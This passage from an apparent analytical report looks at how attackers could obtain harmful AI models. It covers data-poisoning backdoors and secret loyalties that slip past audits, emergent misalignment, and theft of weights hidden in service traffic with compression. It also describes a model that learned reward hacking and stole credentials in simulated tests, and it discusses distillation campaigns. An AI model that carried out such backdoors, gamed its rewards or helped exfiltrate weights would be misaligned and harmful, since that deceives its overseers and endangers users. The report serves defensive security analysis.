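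Banerjee and Aarne think developers would notice sabotage fairly easily, since they routinely measure their models' abilities. Sabotage also takes a lot of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and compared them with matching clean models. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If ε is the corrupted share of the training data, perplexity rose by a fraction of roughly

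Δ ≈ *C* × ε*ᵃ*,

where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Since the damage depends on the corrupted share, a saboteur who faces twice as much clean data needs about twice as much poison, other things being equal.

Subversion can be crude or subtle. A model with a systematic bias might favour one government in every political answer, which evaluators can detect by asking enough such questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger and would keep looking for ways to advance someone's interests without getting caught.

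Bias and backdoors already exist in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who got a backdoor into DeepSeek's R1 by placing text in public code repositories. They judged that models still lacked the intelligence and awareness for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might soon have both. They worry most about states, and doubt that ordinary criminals would plant hidden behaviour when ransomware pays better.

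### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

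The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet the effect was about as strong in both.

A near-constant number of poisoned documents matters because training datasets keep growing. If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the text, that would take about 7,000 poisoned documents of average length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. If the number is constant, the attacker needs 250 for either. A larger dataset also draws on more websites where the attacker could post them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents in larger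 datasets.

The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

None of this shows that 250 documents could make an agent steal. Souly and colleagues didn't give their pre-trained models the realistic further training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that more clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that planting a backdoor that produces gibberish is very different from planting a policy of stealing data. The experiment didn't test models near the size of Kimi K3, which has over 200 times as many weights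 as the largest one tested.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The attacker could replace the program on the server at any time without changing the model again.

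The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Weights in the model | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
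|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect them. All three models were trained on the same text, so the rising success rates suggest that larger models are more susceptible, at least up to 4 billion weights.

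The wording of the poisoned documents greatly affected the results. The results above come from documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of technical notes. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the figure was only 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief.

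The attack also needed far more than 250 documents, as the 0.1% of poison came to about 500,000. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, success with the rare characters fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4% in single training runs. They didn't test the more effective trigger at that level. Even 1.4% could be worthwhile for an attacker if enough people use the agent. But the planted command was always the same, and nobody knows whether poison could teach an agent something more adaptable, such as writing subtle security flaws suited to each customer's software.

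### Getting poison into the training data

An outsider can post as many documents as they like, but can't make a developer train on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public archive of the web. When they swapped in their own text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived filtering. The chance of inclusion for a page chosen at random is therefore

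0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which could be automated. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 of them might not be enough. Graf and colleagues also used stored copies of pages, and live sites may block automated comments. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

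Graf and colleagues then tested planted bias with text that favoured one company over a rival. After pre-training on 0.1% poison, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the bias, whereas the command backdoor was stronger in larger models, possibly because the biased text consisted of questions and answers, much like the imitated conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues.

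### A narrow secret loyalty

Later training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on it to require inside access but succeed more often. An insider doesn't need poisoned data to survive the filters. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used later training to build the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. If a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They were meant to behave as ordinary assistants with everyone else.

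The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out, and almost never when the researchers substituted a different politician. Planting it took about 60,000 training conversations, including examples of when to refuse. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and reply reached 100% in the same kind of model after fewer than 900 examples. More complicated behaviours seem to require an attacker to plant far more documents.

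Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, without looking at their weights. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served never exposed the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best method had a success rate of 17%. These failures may partly be due to the loyalty being fragile. It often didn't appear in an automated auditor's conversations even when the auditor knew everything, and it might not appear with many real users either.

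### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to misbehave in one way may also make it misbehave in ways the trainer didn't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

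Later experiments found the effect in many other settings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to internal features that represent bad characters, including a "toxic persona", and are activated by narrow training on bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misconduct is uneven, so a model may fail badly on some questions and do well on others.

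This can work against an attacker. A criminal who wants an agent that only misdirects payments could end up with one that also insults the clerks, and the firm would soon replace it. However, Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write bad code only when a trigger was present. That model gave aligned answers 99.9% of the time without the trigger, but with it was more misaligned than the version without a backdoor. An insider could therefore use a trigger to hide the broad misconduct as well as the intended behaviour.

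An outsider would probably find it harder to cause emergent misalignment through the web. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably produce it, whereas fine-tuning on artificial instructions and answers based on the same documents did.

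A developer can also cause hidden behaviour without any attacker. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get a better score. It still looked aligned in tests that had no obvious grader. An auditor who found such behaviour would have to work out whether anybody had planted it.

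### Securing the training, checking the data and auditing the model

Defenders can look for tampering in the systems used for training, in the data, or in the finished model.

| Defence | Against an outsider posting on the web | Against an insider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the training systems | Little help beyond keeping the filters secret | Strong, if no one person can change data or weights alone | Slows work down, and senior staff may be able to override it |
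| Checking the data | Can remove poison before training | Can reveal altered or added data | Disguised poison |
| Auditing the model | Can find a backdoor whatever its origin | The same | Auditors may not know what to look for |

Part of securing the training systems is signing each saved version of the weights, so that nobody can secretly swap in a poisoned copy. But an outsider's poisoned data enters through the normal training process, and a signature on the resulting model proves only that nobody altered it afterwards.

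Checking the data means recording where each document came from and filtering out what looks suspicious. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that filters can be accurate enough. If a backdoor needs *n* poisoned documents and a filter catches a share *r* of them, the attacker has to supply

*N* = *n* / (1 − *r*).

If *n* = 250 and the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 250,000 of them, still a tiny part of a leading model's training data. That comparison is a fair warning about large datasets, but it understates the effect of the filter, which multiplies the number of documents needed by a thousand. If each page also has only a 0.13% chance of getting through the ordinary process, the attacker has to try about 190 million pages. The main danger is poison written to pass the filter. Banerjee and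 Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, which got past a model that had been given an exact description of the attack.

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking data than questioning models. They had a model rate 100 training conversations from each of several mixtures for signs of trouble. Where 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. Where about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none if only 0.00016% of the data were poisoned. The method therefore suits small private datasets much better than data from the whole web.

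Auditing a finished model only by questioning it works poorly against backdoors, because there are too many possible triggers to try. Auditors who have the weights can also examine the model's internal state. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the toxic persona feature could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before ordinary tests showed a problem, and that a little fine-tuning on harmless data reversed the misalignment. These results are encouraging for detecting and correcting broad misconduct, but a backdoor may leave no such sign until its trigger appears, and the command backdoor survived extensive clean training.

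### Why the other defences miss planted behaviour

Defences against prompt injection try to detect hostile instructions in what an agent reads, or train the agent to ignore them. They don't cover a file path in the user's own request, which isn't a hostile instruction and comes from someone the agent is supposed to trust. A design such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, doesn't help much if the planning model has the backdoor. That model could write the harmful step into the plan, and only the security policy could stop it.

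Limits on open weights also don't prevent this attack, because the attacker never needs a copy of the weights. A hosted model that learns from the public web can be poisoned by the same data as a model whose weights are published. Making a model's refusals harder to remove doesn't help either, since the tampering comes before release and may have nothing to do with refusals. Hosting helps only afterwards, by letting the provider withdraw the model.

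Least privilege and human approval still work, whatever made the agent misbehave. Hu and colleagues recommend both, along with checking commands before they run.

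## Security studies of stolen and copied models

Attackers can also get a powerful model by stealing or copying one. They can't download a leading hosted model, but they may be able to break into its provider's computers and take the weights, or use it as customers and train a copy on its answers.

Weight theft combines hijacking and building. Like a hijacking, it starts as an attack on a system that someone else built and runs. But the thief has no use for the system's permissions and ends up with a model of their own, as a builder does. The thief can remove its refusals as cheaply as those of an open-weight model, and the stolen model may be much more capable than any a criminal could download. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, the hosted US models that got much further than Kimi K3 were running without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't turn off but someone who stole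 the weights could.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses a framework from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into five classes by operational capacity, roughly the skill, money and time they can put into one operation. It also defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers of the matching class and anyone weaker.

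| Security level | Strongest attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The same intelligence agency can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how much priority it gives the operation. If a state makes stealing a model a top priority, SL4 is no longer enough. Weaker attackers may also move up the scale, since Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make adversaries with fewer resources increasingly capable.

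The RAND report identified 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A thief needs only one of these attacks to work, so excellent protection against most of them doesn't make up for weak protection against the rest.

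These estimates are mostly expert judgement, which is hard to avoid because few developers would let outsiders stage a state-level attack on them and publish the results. A security level is therefore an informed opinion about which attackers would probably fail, rather than a measurement like an attack success rate. Even *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for the top level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" state-level operations. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government organise exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure. Those exercises would produce much better evidence, although the results might well stay secret.

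### Where developers stand

In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate of AI developers' security levels, noting that nobody had stated them publicly. Thiergart also said that some model weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to keep them only in data centres in future.

Banerjee and Aarne describe the implementation of RAND's framework as incomplete. Nevo wants a national sprint to reach SL5, and the SL5 standard is only in its first version. Probably no leading developer has reached SL5, therefore, but this evidence doesn't show whether a typical leading developer could stop a criminal syndicate.

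No theft of a leading hosted model's weights has been publicly confirmed. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood warned that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI, but this general warning does not confirm a specific theft. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try not to leave traces, and a developer that discovered a theft might not announce it.

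### How long it takes to move the weights out

The weights of a leading model are far larger than most things people steal over a network, which gives defenders some time. If a thief sends out *S* bytes at *R* bytes per second, the theft takes

*T* = *S* / *R*.

Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, so nobody needs to steal it, but copying a hosted model of the same size off its servers would take about 39 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 16 days at 1 megabyte a second.

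A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast its servers can send data out. Text takes up little space, so a low limit needn't inconvenience a customer who only wants answers. But a popular service has many customers, and their combined traffic is large. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service with 100 million daily users and ten pages of text for each. That is about 3 terabytes a day, or more than two copies of the 1.4-terabyte model. A limit that lets the whole service run can't stop a thief who can use all of its traffic, but a thief who has to hide the stolen data in a small part of that traffic will take longer.

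Brown and colleagues estimate how much this helps. They imagine a thief who has already broken into the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to accounts the thief controls. The time in days is then

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The table applies the formula to a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. It uses the highest values that Brown and colleagues consider for the thief's accounts (200,000) and for the hidden share (a tenth), so it favours the thief.

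| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with the weights at 1/32 of their size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. Adding speech to a text service gives a thief about a thousand times as much traffic in which to hide stolen data. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, and limiting how much data can pass between them.

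A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection each day is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which gives the text-only thief a 0.2% chance of success without compression and an 83% chance with it. If *p* were 1%, the 83% would fall to 15%. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it probably rises as the thief sends more data, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula is useful for comparing defences, but it can't give the risk to any particular developer.

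An upload limit also does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive and carrying it out of the building. Brown and colleagues leave such insiders out of their threat model.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a compressed model still has to answer customers quickly. A thief doesn't have that constraint and can compress the weights much further, send them out, and then fine-tune the model on the thief's own computers to repair the damage from compression.

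Brown and colleagues compressed an open-weight Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then fine-tuned it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original amount of training text. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model given the same fine-tuning but starting from random weights scored about as well as guessing, so the compressed weights must have kept most of the knowledge.

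The results were worse for a model with 7 billion weights, which received much less fine-tuning. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though more fine-tuning might have recovered some of the loss. Brown and colleagues also suggest that compression of 100 times or more may be possible for larger models, because the compressed weights of a model with 70 billion weights stayed very close to the originals. However, they did not fully test whether that model still worked. A thief would be taking a considerable risk by relying on such extreme compression for a model with trillions of weights.

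The time saved also depends on how many bits per weight the model starts with. The 1.4-terabyte example already assumes four bits, so reducing that to one makes the theft four times as fast, not 16 times. The theft would then take about 10 hours at 10 megabytes a second or four days at 1 megabyte a second.

### Protecting the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three changes that a developer could make to the weights. Fine-tuning a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also considered regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

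The researchers were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are hidden signatures in the weights that record when and where a particular copy was made. A watermark took a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

A watermark could lead investigators to the data centre where a model was stolen, although it doesn't prevent the theft. Investigators would first need to obtain the stolen weights, which is plausible if the thief publishes or sells the model but much less likely if a state keeps it for its own intelligence service.

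### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is a way to copy a model without breaking in to steal it. The copier asks a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. The copier can also have the hosted model write practice tasks, or grade the other model's attempts to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

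A distilled model learns only from what the copier collects. Brown and colleagues note that copies made only by querying the original usually perform much worse than it does. This limits what an ordinary criminal could gain, but it matters less to an AI company that already has a good model and only wants to improve its coding or tool use.

Safeguards carry over less reliably than abilities. A stolen model keeps the original's refusals until the thief removes them, whereas a distilled model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals. The provider's filters and account checks don't carry over in either case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic reported no tests of the resulting models, and a copier can add its own safeguards.

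Refusals protect some knowledge from distillation, because a copier can't collect answers that the hosted model won't give. Distillation is therefore better suited to copying general skills, such as programming, than to copying closely guarded knowledge about weapons. However, a model that has become better at programming may also be better at breaking into computers.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

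In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
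| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow ability.

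Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

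This evidence comes from records that only Anthropic and its partners hold, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But other American companies have described similar activity. Just Security notes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google documented attempts to copy Gemini. These reports make it likely that large-scale copying happened. They are much weaker evidence of how much it improved the Chinese models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what a company learned from them.

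### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

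None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry, however, warned against "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

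Moonshot had already faced a similar accusation in July, when a White House adviser said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a reply from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Kimi K3 launched only about two weeks after Fable 5's public release. That is far too short to train such a model from scratch, so Fable 5 can't have been its main source. It may be long enough for some late fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, especially if Moonshot could switch to a new model as quickly as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

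The advisory's lists of copied models also have problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so copying from it needed no unauthorised access. These problems don't undermine the general claim of large-scale copying, but they are a good reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which.

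People also disagree about whether the copying was wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Several AI experts whom Shen quotes argue that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted, so using them isn't theft of intellectual property. Even if they are right, the complaint about fraudulent accounts remains. For the risk of harmful AI, whether the copying counts as fraud or theft matters less than what the copier does next. None of these companies is accused of trying to build a tool for criminals, but when one publishes the weights of a more capable model, criminals can download it too.

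### Defences against theft and against copying

Weight theft and distillation require largely different defences, because a thief has to get past the provider's security, while someone distilling a model already has access to it as a customer.

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the provider | The weights | Answers, through the normal service |
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy, or a slightly damaged one after compression | A different model with some of the same abilities |
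| Main defences | Secure hardware, few people with access, upload limits, checks on insiders | Checks on customers' identities, detection of bulk querying, sharing of warnings between companies |
| What the provider can do on discovering it | Cut off the thief if the transfer is still going on, and perhaps trace a watermark later | Close the accounts and deny the copier answers from newer models |

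Upload limits barely affect distillation. If the replies in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted were 1,000 words each, they would total less than 100 gigabytes, or about 7% of the 1.4-terabyte model. The copier also doesn't need to hide the replies, since the service is meant to send them. Account checks similarly do little to stop someone who has broken into the server or works for the provider.

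Anthropic has tightened identity checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which it says copiers exploited most often. It also shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. Sharing helps because a copier can spread requests over several providers, so that each sees only part of the campaign. But Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, so these measures probably do more to make copying harder than to prevent it.

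NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing. The objection is serious because a firm that uses a hosted model to read thousands of invoices, like a copier, sends many similar requests, and a subtly wrong answer could make it pay the wrong amount. Limiting a suspicious account's speed or asking its owner for proof of identity would do less damage when the provider is mistaken.

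Neither set of defences fully protects the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the earlier framework to the techniques developers use to train better models, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. It draws on expert consultations, a literature review and a gap analysis. Its main point is persuasive even without experiments: a developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but employees carry techniques in their heads and can pass some on in a short conversation. Someone who learns a technique that way still has to pay for the computers and data to train a model with it.

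## Estimates of what it takes to build a harmful model

An attacker who can't steal a good model, and doesn't want to modify somebody else's, could train one from scratch. Much of the cost is for computation, because training adjusts billions of weights over trillions of tokens of text. Outsiders can estimate the computation from the number of weights and the number of training tokens, which developers of open-weight models often publish.

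### From tokens to chip-hours

The number of operations in a training run, *C*, is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses on each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight.

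DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a useful historical case because DeepSeek disclosed so much about it. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

*C* ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the same figure. Using all 671 billion weights would give an answer 18 times too high.

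If each chip manages *r* operations per second in practice, the run takes

*H* = *C* / (3600 × *r*)

chip-hours. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a common level of precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that maximum. The run then takes about 2.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.6 million at a rent of $2 an hour.

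DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run and 2.788 million including the later stages of training. DeepSeek put the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The rough estimate is 14% too low for the main run because the chips averaged about 34% of their maximum speed, not the assumed 40%. The match is good, but it can't show that DeepSeek reported honestly, because the estimate uses DeepSeek's own values for *N* and *D*.

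### What the $5.6 million omits

DeepSeek stated that its figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. The main run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so at $25,000 each, buying them would cost about $50 million. The US agencies that accused DeepSeek of distillation said the figure also omits the cost of the copied data.

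The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what the final run would cost someone who already had the data and knew exactly what to do. A criminal gang starting from nothing would also have to pay for failed attempts, though reading DeepSeek's published methods could save it some money.

Leading developers spend far more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This pays for research and serving customers as well as training, so it isn't the price of a single model, but it indicates the scale of spending an attacker would be competing with in trying to match the best hosted models.

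### Newer models

Epoch AI has also estimated the training computation of some later models. The table applies DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation to each of them, so the resulting costs can be compared with each other but are not what the companies paid. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Operations | Cost at DeepSeek-V3's rate | Index |
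|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $36 million | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $850 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $110 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | 148 |

Epoch AI labels its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But even if the Grok 4 figure is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 reached about the same score as Grok 4 half a year later with far less computation. Distillation and tuning to public benchmarks may each explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is a problem for laws that apply only above a computation threshold.

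The computation needed for a given score also falls over time. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with about a sixth of the operations. If those two models were typical, the requirement would be falling by a factor of almost three each year.

### Three prices for a harmful model

| What the attacker does | Price | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | $5.6 million (DeepSeek) | Research, failed runs, staff and data |
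| Tries to add harmful skill to gpt-oss | At least $1 million (the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed) | Expert data and staff |
| Removes refusals from a model with 70 billion weights | Under $200 (Hadley) | The skill to do it, unless the attacker downloads a finished copy |

These prices are for different models in different years, and none is a quote that a criminal could get. But the first is about 28,000 times the last, so no plausible correction would change their order. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) counts hundreds of finished copies of gpt-oss alone that have had their refusals removed.

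A successful ransomware gang might be able to raise $5.6 million, but it would have little reason to spend it on training. It would get a model like DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download for free and which newer free models have long surpassed. Training from scratch makes sense only for an attacker who needs something no published model offers, such as more ability than the best open-weight model has, knowledge that developers have filtered out of their training data, or certainty that nobody else has planted a backdoor. States and a few large firms have such needs. They also have the staff and can explain why they want thousands of chips.

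Small specialised models may be an exception. In their filtering experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Each would take about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train and cost about $40,000 at DeepSeek-V3's rate, which many people could afford. But those models couldn't act as agents, so an attacker would usually do better to fine-tune a stronger model on the same specialised text.

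Many attackers don't need to modify a model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but their finding fits what UK AISI and CAISI saw in earlier Chinese models. In a separate experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack.

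### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

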